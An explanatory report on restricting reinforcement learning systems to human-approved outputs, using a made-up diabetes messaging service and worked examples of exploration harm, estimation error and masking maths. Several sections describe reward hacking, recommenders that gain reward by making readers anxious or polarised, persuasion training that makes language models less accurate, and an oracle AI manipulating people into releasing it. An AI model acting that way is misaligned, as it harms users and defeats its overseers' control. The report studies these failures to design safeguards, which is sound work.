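# Restricting a reinforcement learning system to outputs that people have approved

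## How a learning system chooses what to show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. The term comes from experimental psychology, where a reinforcement is an event that makes an animal's response more likely to recur in the same situation (Barto, *Reinforcement Learning*). Engineers have used the method on board games and robots, and companies and hospitals use it to choose which advertisements, articles, lesson hints or health messages to show people. Because such a program learns by trying things on its users, it may show one of them something misleading or harmful. One safeguard is to have people decide beforehand what is acceptable in each situation, and to restrict the program to those choices as it learns.

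### A service with three states and four messages

A small made-up service illustrates the parts of a learning system. Once a day, it sends people who take tablets for diabetes one of four texts: "take your tablet", "well done", "go for a walk" or "call your clinic". Each text is an output, meaning anything the system can show a user (called an action in the technical literature). Before sending a text, the service looks up the user's state, which is what it knows about the user and the situation at that moment. The three possible states are that the user missed a dose, took every dose or reported dizziness. An electronic pill bottle records the first two, and the user can report dizziness by text, which overrides the bottle's record.

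A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each output in each state. After a missed dose, the service might send "take your tablet" with probability 0.7 and each of the other three messages with probability 0.1. With three states and four messages, the policy consists of twelve probabilities. A programmer can set these permanently, or the service can learn by adjusting them to increase the reward, which here is the fraction of doses the user takes the next day. If the user takes one of the two tablets due that day, the reward is 0.5.

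Real services differ from this one mostly in size. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, sent daily texts to 29 patients with type 2 diabetes from a set of 128 that the researchers had written. Their reward was also the fraction of daily doses taken. Their state held far more than three values, including age, employment, the number of medications, the days since each kind of message had last gone out, and whether the patient had already taken that day's medication. The program picked features, such as positive or negative framing or a mention of loved ones, rather than a specific text, and one of the matching texts was then chosen at random.

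*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar service for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, which used step counts as the reward. Some of the service's texts come close to "well done" and "go for a walk". *Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes* (Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier pilot in which a system learned which feedback message to send to each patient in each situation.

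### Learning by trying

A reward shows how well the sent message did but not how the other three would have done. Barto treats this as a key difference from supervised learning, where the program is given the right answer for each example. The service therefore has to try the alternatives and keep track of how each one does.

The simplest method is to keep a running average of the rewards for each message in each state. Suppose the service has sent "take your tablet" four times after a missed dose, and the rewards were 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, an average of 0.75. The fifth time, the user takes nothing the next day, so the reward is 0. The new average is the old one plus a fifth of the difference between the new reward and the old average: 0.75 + (0 − 0.75)/5 = 0.60. If "call your clinic" has been sent three times in the same state and averages 0.67, it now has the higher average. But with only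 five trials of one message and three of the other, the order could easily change again.

This is why the system explores, which means showing outputs whose effect is uncertain in order to learn about them. A common method is to send the message with the best results so far nine times in ten and otherwise pick at random among all four messages. The best message so far is then sent with probability 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025. The random pick doesn't depend on what a message says, so without some restriction the service will eventually send every message in every state.

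Aguilera and colleagues used a subtler method called Thompson sampling. For each message, the program draws a random value from the range that the data so far make plausible, then sends the message with the highest draw. A message with little data has a wide range, so the program still tries it even when its average is mediocre. In one arm of their trial, participants received motivational messages at random, so each of four options (three kinds of message, or none) came up about a quarter of the time. In the arm with the learning program, the shares were 37% for messages about the benefits of walking, 34% for messages about opportunities to walk, 19% for messages meant to build confidence, and 9% for no message.

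The made-up service is a bandit, a simple reinforcement learner that picks one output at a time and ignores effects on later states. When the choice depends on a state, the learner is called a contextual bandit and the state is called a context. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes a loop in which a context arrives, the program picks an action from a finite set, and a reward comes back. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, explains the mathematical assumption that the choice doesn't affect which state comes next.

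The assumption that today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's situation is roughly true for an advertisement on a web page but false for the diabetes service, since a reminder that works turns tomorrow's "missed a dose" into "took every dose". Full reinforcement learning handles this by adding up later rewards as well, usually with a discount. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by a number γ between 0 and 1, the one after that by γ², and so on. If γ is zero, only the next reward matters, as in a bandit. Both of the 2024 diabetes trials still used contextual bandits, presumably because a bandit can learn something useful from a few dozen patients.

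### Which message in which state

Suppose the clinic's reviewers now go through the twelve pairs of state and message, and mark each one as acceptable or not.

| State | "Take your tablet" | "Well done" | "Go for a walk" | "Call your clinic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a dose | approved | no | approved | approved |
| Took every dose | no | approved | approved | approved |
| Reports dizziness | no | no | no | approved |

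They approve seven pairs and refuse five. "Take your tablet" is good advice after a missed dose and bad advice otherwise. Someone who has taken every dose may read it as a request to take one more, and an extra dose of the diabetes tablet gliclazide can be dangerous, according to *Side effects of gliclazide* from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The risk is more immediate for a dizzy user, who may already have low blood sugar. Dizziness is a symptom of it, as the NHS's *Low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia)* explains, and gliclazide can cause it. A lot of exercise without extra carbohydrate also makes low blood sugar more likely, which rules out "go for a walk" for a dizzy user. "Well done" is untrue after a missed dose, and a dizzy user could take it as an all-clear.

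Reviewers who judged each message only once, without regard to state, could not reproduce this table. They might approve all four messages because each is sensible for somebody, which would allow the five bad pairs along with the seven good ones. Or they might approve only messages that are safe for everybody, in which case the service could send only "call your clinic" and would have no choice to learn.

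Standard reinforcement learning notation can express which outputs people have approved for each state. Barto defines A(s) as the set of actions that the program can execute in state s, and the policy assigns probability only to those actions. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) shows how human judgement can determine A(s). A function assigns a 1 or a 0 to each pair of state and action, and A(s) contains the actions that have a 1 in state s. Researchers had mostly used such functions to exclude invalid actions, but they can also encode rules based on human expertise. In a system restricted to approved messages, A(s) is the approved list for state s, and for a dizzy user it contains one message. A step called the mask gives every message outside the list a probability of zero.

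If the service ends up sending one fixed message per state, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to do that without the table. With the table, there are 3 × 3 × 1 = 9, and the service learns which of those to use.

The table works well only if the messages approved for a state suit every user in it. The NHS advises patients who miss a dose of gliclazide to take it when they remember, unless the next dose is almost due, in which case they should skip the missed one. The state "Missed a dose" covers both cases, so "take your tablet" is wrong for some of the users in that row. Splitting the state in two fixes this but adds a row and four more decisions. A harder problem is that the state contains only what the system knows. Someone who feels dizzy and does not text back stays in one of the other two rows, where "go for a walk" is approved. This is plausible, since My Diabetes My Way's *Hypoglycaemia*,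 a Scottish health service page, warns that people may not notice the late signs of low blood sugar in themselves.

Approval also requires only that a message be acceptable, not that it be the best possible. The NHS tells people with diabetes who have symptoms of low blood sugar to check it if they can and to eat or drink something sugary, such as a small glass of fruit juice. None of the four messages gives that advice. "Call your clinic" is the only one a reviewer could approve, and somebody would have to write a better message before the system could show it.

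### Where people can step in

Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, points out that somebody has to define the actions, states and reward before a reinforcement learning system can learn. After that, people can approve outputs in advance, ban known bad ones, stop an output just before it goes out, penalise it afterwards through the reward, or audit the logs.

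Approving and banning both give each pair a yes or a no, but they differ in how they treat a pair that nobody has considered. Suppose a colleague adds a fifth text, "have a glass of fruit juice", which creates three new pairs. If the system uses a list of approved outputs, it sends the text to no one until a reviewer has looked at it in each state. With a list of banned outputs, it can send the text right away, whether or not the user is dizzy. Bans also serve purposes other than safety. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, mention experts who disallow certain actions during training so that the model learns faster.

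A person, or a program standing in for one, can block a learner's output just before it reaches the user. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the strongest version, in which a human replaces any action that breaks a constraint with another. This prevents all violations, provided the human always has the right action available. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with a simulated figure on a grid with lava pits. If the figure is about to step into one, the overseer cancels the move, leaves the figure where it was, and sends back a large negative reward as though it had fallen in. The learner gets no signal that anyone intervened, but it becomes less likely to try the move again. In the paper's experiments, programs acted as the overseer because a person would have had a huge amount of work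 and could have slowed training too much.

A penalty can also be used on its own. A nurse reads a complaint about "go for a walk" and flags the message, and the service records a reward of −1 in place of the usual fraction. The average reward for that message in that state drops, and the policy chooses it less often. By then, one dizzy user has received the text, and a program that explores at random will still send it now and then. Training on human ratings, the method behind ChatGPT, also works through the reward. People compare or rank outputs, and their preferences guide what the model learns.

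In auditing, which comes last, someone reads through what the service sent and to whom. Nothing changes until that person acts on what they find. Of the five, auditing is probably the most likely to reveal that the states themselves are wrong, for instance that "take your tablet" keeps reaching people whose next dose is nearly due.

From here on, this report covers approval beforehand. It differs from other kinds of approval because a person has judged every pair of state and output before any user can receive it, and the system cannot use a pair that the reviewers left out, however high the reward. The workload also differs. Lauffenburger and colleagues' program sent 5,143 texts to its 29 patients in six months. Checking each message before it went out would have taken 5,143 decisions, and more with every new patient. Reviewing the stock of 128 texts beforehand takes 128 decisions for each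 state that the reviewers distinguish, however many patients join.

The drawback is that reviewers must think of the states in advance. Abel and colleagues write that with live supervision the overseer can wait to see which states come up, an advantage that matters most when the overseer knows little about the environment or about how well the program learns. Reviewers can also be too strict. Taylor warns that a program with too small a set of actions cannot reach the best performance. For example, a cautious clinic that removed "go for a walk" from every row would never find out whom walking helps.

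## Why unrestricted choice can lead to harmful outputs

An approved list takes up reviewers' time and may exclude good outputs, so it is worth having only if a system without one would do real harm. We can expect such harm for four reasons. The system has to show an output to learn its effect, the reward may favour a harmful output, a harmful output may look good by chance, and a system that plans ahead may earn more reward by changing what its users believe or want. A remedy for one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

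### Harm from exploration

Suppose a service has 100 outputs, 5 of them harmful, and makes a million choices, a tenth of them at random. Of the 100,000 random choices, about 5,000 will land on a harmful output. Faster learning doesn't lower that number, because random choices don't depend on what the program has learned. Even if the program ranked the five harmful outputs last from the first day, it would keep showing them at the same rate.

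*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, points out that common exploration methods, which either choose actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, make no attempt to avoid danger. It adds that more organised exploration could be worse, because a program that follows one bad plan for a while may do more damage than one that makes scattered random errors.

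*Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that explores by showing millions of new items billions of times in total. A model predicts which items will become popular, but the system still gives some traffic to the items expected to get low engagement, in case the model is wrong. Low expected engagement doesn't mean an item is harmful, but a harmful item in the same pool would get some traffic too.

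The best reply is to explore more cleverly, for example with Thompson sampling, which tries poor outputs less often as data comes in. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) restates a limit on this approach that Lai and Robbins proved. Over T choices, a learner that reliably finds the best output must try each inferior one at least about ln T / D times. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger when the inferior output's rewards are easier to tell from the best one's.

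Suppose users click the best output 10% of the time and each of five harmful outputs 2% of the time. D is then about 0.051. With a million choices, ln T is 13.8, so the learner shows each harmful output about 270 times, or about 1,350 times for all five. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) derives a matching upper limit for the best algorithms. Both results are exact only as T approaches infinity, so 1,350 is a rough figure.

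That is still a large improvement on 5,000, and the advantage grows over time. Over a billion choices, the clever learner shows harmful outputs about 2,000 times and the random one about five million times. But these figures depend on harmful outputs getting fewer clicks. If users click a harmful output more than any other, the clever learner will only find it sooner.

*Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) offers a different safeguard, an algorithm that keeps performance close to that of a known policy at every step, with high probability. Under the paper's assumptions, the extra loss of reward from this constraint doesn't grow with time. A clinic could start from the messages its nurses normally send and let the program depart from them only slightly. Because the algorithm measures performance by reward, however, it protects users only from harms that lower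 the reward.

Companies can also point out that exploration seems to do the average user little harm, though average viewing time can't show whether a few people saw something that hurt them. *PIE* (2023) describes a live test in which adding exploration to a recommender had no statistically significant effect on how much video people watched or whether they came back. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that ordinary tests often find a neutral or negative effect on engagement and miss benefits that come later, as the system discovers more good content.

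Medical research holds experiments to strict ethical rules. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) argues that experiments run by learning programs should follow the same rules as classic randomised ones, including informed consent and a favourable balance of risk and benefit for every option. An output that any sensible reviewer would refuse does not meet this standard, even before anyone has seen it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) treats exploration as being as risky as releasing an untested system.

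### Rewards that favour a harmful output

Suppose a health site can show "Five foods that cure diabetes", which users click 6% of the time, or "Five foods that help control blood sugar", which they click 4% of the time. The first headline is false, but a system rewarded for clicks will learn to show it, even if every click is counted accurately.

More data makes this worse, because the accurate headline becomes less likely to be ahead by luck. The chance of that is roughly one in four after 100 showings of each headline, about 2% after 1,000, and practically zero after 10,000.

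In this failure, often called reward hacking, the program does exactly what the reward measures, but in a way nobody intended. It can happen with most measures of engagement because people engage for many reasons. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) train a program to write social media posts using real likes, replies and reposts. They say that high engagement might reflect quality, but also controversy or manipulation, and they describe engagement as a noisy, biased signal that is open to gaming.

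There is direct evidence that more persuasive messages can be less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models (systems that write new text word by word) in three experiments with 76,977 people. Additional training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and different instructions by as much as 27%. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also systematically made their claims less accurate. This is stronger evidence than simulated clicks because real people did the judging, though it concerns political arguments, not headlines or health messages.

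The argument matters more for some rewards than for others. The diabetes trial by Lauffenburger and colleagues rewarded doses taken, which is close to what the patients' doctors wanted. A message could still raise that number by frightening people or leading someone to take a tablet they should have skipped, but rewarding doses leaves much less room for conflict than rewarding clicks.

### Estimates that look better than the truth

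Even a perfect reward is noisy. Suppose a service has shown each of 100 equally good outputs 400 times, and each has a true click rate of 5%. The measured click rates will scatter around 5% with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points.

The output with the highest measured click rate probably ranks first by luck, and the expected error in its rate can be calculated. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the expected distance between the highest and lowest draws from a normal distribution as 5.015 standard deviations for 100 draws and 2.326 for 5. By symmetry, the highest draw is expected to be half that distance above the true value, or about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 outputs and 1.2 for 5. The highest measured click rate is therefore expected to be 7.7% among 100 outputs and 6.3% among 5.

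Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that choosing the option with the highest estimate is enough to cause it, even when the estimates are unbiased. The overrating is greatest when the options' true values are equal and shrinks as those values move apart. This pattern still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction replacing some faulty simulation results.

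If all 100 outputs are equally good, choosing one that only looks better does no harm. The danger comes from outputs with little data. If the service has shown an output only 25 times, the standard deviation of its measured click rate is 4.4 percentage points. About one time in eight, such an output will get three or more clicks, giving it a measured rate of at least 12%, well above the highest rate among the others. Harmful outputs may well be among those with little data, if careful staff have mostly avoided them.

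Smith and Winkler's remedy combines each estimate with what was plausible beforehand. If past experience counts as 400 showings with a 5% click rate, three clicks in 25 showings become 23 in 425, or 5.4%, and the lucky output no longer stands out. Technion's *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025), a set of lecture slides, accepts that this works but notes the practical difficulty of obtaining the prior probabilities.

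Another remedy is pessimism, which scores each output by the low end of its plausible range. If the low end is set two standard deviations below the measured click rate, the well-tested leader scores about 5% and the output with three clicks in 25 scores below zero. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) recommends this for programs that learn from old records, since they cannot try an output and adjust to the result. Pessimism keeps out poorly tested outputs, including good ones, but still lets through a harmful output that has plenty of data and a high reward.

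A system that learns from live users corrects this error as it runs, because it shows the overrated output more often and the output's average reward falls. Estimation error on its own is therefore mainly a problem for programs that learn from a fixed set of records, although live users still receive the overrated output while the system corrects its estimate.

A model can severely overestimate the gains from choices based on its own predictions. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) built a simulation of refugees and cities in which no placement policy could raise employment above what random placement achieved. They then trained a model to predict each person's chance of a job in each city, used it to choose placements, and estimated the gain from the model's predictions. This common method reported false gains of around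 60%.

Their explanation is that optimisation selects for the model's errors. A model can be accurate on average over past placements but wrong about those that a new policy favours. Choosing a policy with a model fitted to one half of the data and evaluating it with a model fitted to the other half doesn't solve this, because both models can be wrong in the same direction. Of 55 papers on such decisions in the journal *Management Science*, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation. However, after seeing the criticism, one of the refugee-matching groups used a sounder method and established that its policy did bring gains.

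### Gaining reward by changing the user

The arguments so far assume that users don't change. Suppose a news app can show a reader either a balanced article every day or an alarming one every day. He opens 5% of the balanced articles. He has only a 3% chance of opening the first alarming article, but its headline leaves him anxious, and from the next day on he opens 8% of similar articles.

A bandit compares click rates of 5% and 3% and shows the balanced article. A learner that plans ahead also counts later rewards, discounted by γ. The balanced articles then total 0.05/(1 − γ) and the alarming ones 0.03 + 0.08γ/(1 − γ). The alarming total is larger whenever γ is above 0.4. At γ = 0.9 the totals are 0.50 and 0.75, so the program shows the alarming articles, which get fewer clicks at first but make the reader anxious and more likely to click later.

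Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analyse this with a causal diagram. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click an article on federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that a realistic model has to include the user's opinions, which the system cannot observe. Those opinions affect later clicks, and recommendations can change them, so the program can gain reward by changing what the user thinks. They argue that no practical redesign of the state would easily prevent this. In their simulation, a standard learning program came to polarise its simulated users.

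The simplest remedy is to stop the program from planning ahead. In the example, any γ below 0.4 is enough. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the same idea to a much harder case, an AI of unlimited intelligence that can only answer questions and would gain from manipulating people into releasing it. The paper gives the AI a list of allowed answers and a reward that depends only on its next answer.

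Approving each answer separately may not prevent harm if the reward covers several answers, because the AI might give a series in which each answer is safe by itself but the combination is dangerous. The same problem applies to any list of approved outputs. For example, a reviewer might reasonably approve each of thirty alarming articles, but reading all thirty in a row could still change the reader.

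A short horizon doesn't remove all influence on the reader, and it has drawbacks of its own. A bandit can make the reader anxious by accident while exploring. Without any planning, it will then keep showing him alarming articles because 8% is higher than 5%. A program that ignores later effects also can't learn to choose messages whose benefits come slowly.

### Design choices in the policy literature

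Gilbert, Dean and colleagues argue in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, that the risks of a reinforcement learning system come from its design. They write that much depends on how designers set up the task, whereas the main question with other kinds of machine learning is whether the outputs are acceptable. They conclude that someone should examine the setup before the system starts to learn.

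The paper links each of four design choices to a risk. Designers decide how far ahead the program plans, which affects what information it uses and can carry information from one part of life into another where it doesn't belong. They define the reward, which may invite reward hacking. They also choose which states and actions to include, which can shift authority from public bodies to the company if the system comes to dominate its field. The paper calls this shift regulatory capture. Finally, designers may train several programs together, and these programs can adapt to each other faster than regulators can respond.

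Two of these, the reward and the planning horizon, match the arguments above. The false headline succeeds because of the reward, and the planning horizon determines whether making a reader anxious increases the system's reward. According to the white paper, both short and long horizons can cause problems on social media. A system with a very short horizon has trouble telling content that people value from content that merely catches their attention. One with a long horizon might learn to detect when users are losing interest and steer them back, which could make them dependent on it.

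The worry about authority also applies to an approved list, because whoever chooses the actions on it decides what the system can tell patients or readers. Gilbert and colleagues propose that designers publish "Reward Reports" recording which states, actions and rewards they chose and why, and update these reports as the system runs. For an approved list, designers could also use the report to name the reviewers and explain the reviewers' reasons.

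None of the four choices specifically covers exploration or estimation error. The white paper does object that technology companies are not held to established ethical standards for the experiments on people that this kind of learning involves.

### Which remedies answer which argument

Besides restricting the outputs, designers can improve the reward, add penalties, train in simulation, or learn from old records.

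| Remedy | Exploration | Wrong reward | Estimation error | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better reward | no | yes, if someone can measure it | no | partly |
| Penalties | partly | yes, if someone notices the harm | no | partly |
| Simulation | yes, during training | no | no, and may add to it | no |
| Old records | yes, for the new system | no | no, and often adds to it | no |

A better reward would address the problem of the false headline directly. The site could reward correct answers to a short quiz about blood sugar instead of clicks. But few readers would take the quiz, so each estimate would rest on less data and be noisier. The program would also still have to show the false headline to find out that readers learn nothing from it. A reward based on readers' long-term wellbeing would help with the problem of influence as well, if anyone could measure it, but the measure would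 have to distinguish readers who are well informed from readers whom the system has made content.

Penalties can work if they are large enough and people report the harm. In the headline example, the penalty has to cancel an advantage of two clicks per hundred showings. If one reader in a thousand complains, each complaint must subtract more than 20 clicks' worth of reward. If no one realises that the headline is false, no one complains and the penalty is never applied. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) found that penalties greatly reduced harmful choices while a simulated car was learning to drive, but a program could detect every harmful choice in that simulation. With real users, the system receives its first penalty only after it has harmed someone.

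Simulation is the most direct way to prevent harm from exploration, because the program makes its early mistakes on simulated users instead of real people. But it works only as well as the simulated users resemble real ones, and a program that searches for reward will also find the simulator's errors, much as the refugee-placement method exploited the errors of its model. Even an accurate simulator doesn't fix the reward. If simulated readers prefer the false headline, as real readers do, the program will learn to show it.

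A system can also learn from old records without new trials, but those records contain nothing about outputs that the old system never showed, and little about those it rarely showed. If the old system chose at random with known probabilities, evaluators can soundly check a new policy on records they have set aside. They use the cases where the new policy would have chosen the same output as the old system, and give more weight to those where the old system was less likely to choose it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that this avoids overrating the new policy as long as the learning program never sees the outcomes in the records set aside.

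Checking a new policy against the old system's records takes a lot of data when there are many outputs. If the old system chose evenly among 100 outputs, about 100 of every 10,000 records match the new policy's choice. At a click rate of 5%, those records contain about five clicks. With only five outputs, about 2,000 records match, and they contain about 100 clicks. Records also go out of date as people's preferences change, which *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) discusses.

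*Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) shows how training toward a sound goal can produce worse results in this setting. It studies recommenders that earn a reward for predicting the next item in a user's history. The paper proves that this training could never lower the hit rate of a recommender's top recommendations if the recommender had the true probability of every item. In practice, the training does lower the hit rate, because the reward reflects only the single item the user happened to choose, the recommender updates only the few candidates it sampled, and one network has to serve all users.

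*Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) handles gaps in the recorded data by excluding any action that was too rare in it. The program then learns to choose among the remaining actions. In simulated robot control, this method always found a better policy than the one that had produced the data. The more common approach is to penalise the program for straying from past behaviour, but a high enough estimated reward can outweigh the penalty.

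This limit works like an approved list, but it selects outputs by how often they have been used instead of by human judgement. That makes it easy to apply, and it handles estimation error well. But it would keep a harmful message that the old system sent every day and remove a good one that a nurse wrote last week.

### Starting from a capable language model

A program that starts with no knowledge has to learn from experience that "go for a walk" is bad advice for a dizzy diabetic. A modern language model has been trained on a great deal of text about low blood sugar and will usually avoid the mistake from the start. If a model filtered out nine in ten harmful outputs before the random choice, the 5,000 harmful showings would fall to about 500. The exploration argument is therefore much weaker for such systems, but it still applies because the model may have no information about this patient's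 dizziness or the clinic's new phone number.

The model's general knowledge can reduce estimation error by supplying the prior probabilities that Smith and Winkler's correction needs. But a system that writes its own text can compare far more candidates than any list contains, which increases the error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies programs that generate N answers and keep the one with the highest estimated reward. It cites the standard result that the highest of N normal draws averages no more than √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. This limit is 5.3 for a million candidates, compared with the average of 2.5 for a hundred, so the overrating grows slowly. With real reward models, a wider search may also turn up odd answers on which the estimates are badly wrong.

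Knowing that an output is harmful does little to stop a model from learning to produce it when the reward favors it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two language models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and trained them on the versions a simulated audience preferred. Although the models were told to stay truthful, harmful content rose in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, as judged by another language model. The share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model under one training method, but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other model. Real people preferred the trained model's sales pitches in 56% of comparisons, so at least the gain in appeal carried over from the simulated audience. Both models were small, and stronger ones may resist this pressure better, but training still pushes a model toward what is rewarded,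 whatever it knew beforehand.

The influence argument is probably stronger for language models. A learner that begins with no knowledge has to discover by trial and error that anxious readers click more, and it may never collect enough data to do so. A language model has already learned much of what people have written about fear, flattery and persuasion, so if its reward covers a long series of conversations, it has less to learn before it can increase that reward by changing the user.

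## What an approved list guarantees in theory

An approved list restricts what a system can show regardless of what it has learned, unlike better rewards, penalties, simulators and old records, which affect the learning itself. The protection is therefore easy to prove, but it is also narrow because the proof covers one output at a time, in states that somebody has described.

### The restricted problem

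In state s, the learner may choose only from A(s). The reward, the discount factor γ and the transitions between states don't change. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014) studies a similar arrangement in which a program gives a doctor a set of good treatments for each state and the doctor picks one. With an approved list, people write the sets and the program picks instead.

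Milani Fard and Pineau require every set to contain at least one action, and a service needs the same rule. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a lane-changing system that hands over to adaptive cruise control when no safe action remains. In the diabetes service, "call your clinic" is on all three lists, so none of them is empty. If a list were empty, reviewers would have to decide whether sending nothing is acceptable.

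Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) note in *Confessions of a Masked MDP* that when the permitted actions are already known, as with an approved list, learning is statistically the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. They study the harder case in which nobody has worked out which actions are permitted, for instance because checking one building design against its constraints takes a long simulation. The learner must then find out by trying actions. They prove that, in the worst case, the reward any learner loses this way grows with the number of independent features that determine permission, even if each attempt reveals exactly whether the action was permitted. A patient's reaction to a bad message is much less exact. Reviewers check messages in advance so that they don't have to be tested on patients.

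### The mask in a learner that estimates values

Many learners keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that follows from showing output a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After each step, the learner moves the old estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state.

The mask has to act in two places. When the learner chooses an output, it takes the highest estimate among the outputs in A(s). When it computes the target, it takes the highest estimate among the outputs approved for the next state s′:

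target = reward + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) among the a′ in A(s′))

Suppose the service sends "take your tablet" after a missed dose, and the user takes every dose the next day. The reward is 1 and the next state is "took every dose". The estimates in that state are 6 for "take your tablet", 5 for "well done", 4.5 for "go for a walk" and 4 for "call your clinic". Reviewers have refused "take your tablet" in that state, so with γ = 0.9 the correct target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. A program that did not apply the mask here would compute 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The 6 may be only a starting guess, and because the service never sends that message in that state, no data will correct it.

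A system that applies the mask when choosing but not in the target still produces only approved outputs, but it can choose poorly among them. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small example. A learner first chooses between two routes. The lower route gives a reward of 2. The upper route leads to a second choice, between a forbidden action with a reward of 3 and a permitted one with a reward of 1. If the learner applies the mask only when choosing, it values the upper route at 3, takes it, finds the forbidden action blocked, and gets 1. If it also applies the mask in the target, it values the upper route at only 1, so it takes the lower route and gets 2.

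*RECREG* (2026) proves that repeated updates of this kind converge to the best values attainable under a restriction if rewards are bounded and γ is less than 1. Each full pass over the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9, 22 passes cut it to less than a tenth of its original size.

### The mask in a learner that outputs probabilities

Other learners give each output a score and turn the scores into probabilities, usually with softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The mask removes the unapproved outputs before the division. For example, if three outputs have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and reviewers have refused the one with the highest score, the mask removes it and softmax divides all the probability between the other two.

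| Output | Score | e to that power | Probability without the mask | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Approved | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Approved | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

With the mask, the sum is 2.72 + 1.00 = 3.72, and the two approved outputs get probabilities of 2.72/3.72 = 0.73 and 1.00/3.72 = 0.27. Programmers usually do this by replacing the refused output's score with a large negative number, such as minus 100 million, which a computer turns into a probability of zero.

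The mask has to apply when the system learns as well as when it chooses an action. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through a case with four actions that have equal scores, one of them invalid. The learner picks a valid action and receives a reward of 1. The correct update direction is +0.67 for the chosen action, −0.33 for each of the other two valid actions and zero for the invalid one. If the program ignores the mask when it computes the update, the direction is +0.75 for the chosen action and −0.25 for each of the other three, including the invalid one, which the learner could never have picked.

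The masked update has been proved correct for the policy that the system actually follows. In a test game, learners whose update didn't match that policy had final scores that were about as good or better, but their policies fluctuated more during training. On the largest map, they needed 49% of the training time to reach the target score, compared with 18% for learners using the correct update.

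### Never, as opposed to rarely

Under either method, the probability of an unapproved output is zero at every step. The expected number of times that users see one is the sum of those probabilities, so it is also zero, however many choices the system makes. This doesn't depend on the reward, the amount of data or the quality of the estimates, so it holds from the first day. Abel and colleagues prove the same thing for their blocking program, which can prevent any given set of state–action pairs from ever occurring.

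The guarantee covers exploration as long as the random picks also come from A(s). After a missed dose, a service that explores one time in ten would send its best approved message with probability 0.933 and each of the other two approved messages with probability 0.033, and it would never send "well done". In the earlier example of random exploration, the number of harmful showings falls from about 5,000 to zero if reviewers refuse the five harmful outputs.

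A penalty can't rule out an output entirely. Suppose repeated penalties have lowered the refused output's score in the table from 2 to −3. Its probability is then about 1.3%, so it would appear about 13,000 times in a million choices. For it to appear less than once in a million, its score would have to fall to about −12.5, and users would have to see the output each time it was penalized along the way. *VAM* (2026), a paper on training a language model to play chess, makes the general point that a finite penalty discourages forbidden actions, but the best policy avoids them entirely only in the limit of an infinite penalty. Even that result applies only to a policy that has finished learning.

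Reboul and colleagues also object to penalties because they combine a fixed fact, whether an action is permissible, with a noisy reward in a single number. The learner then has to separate the two using data.

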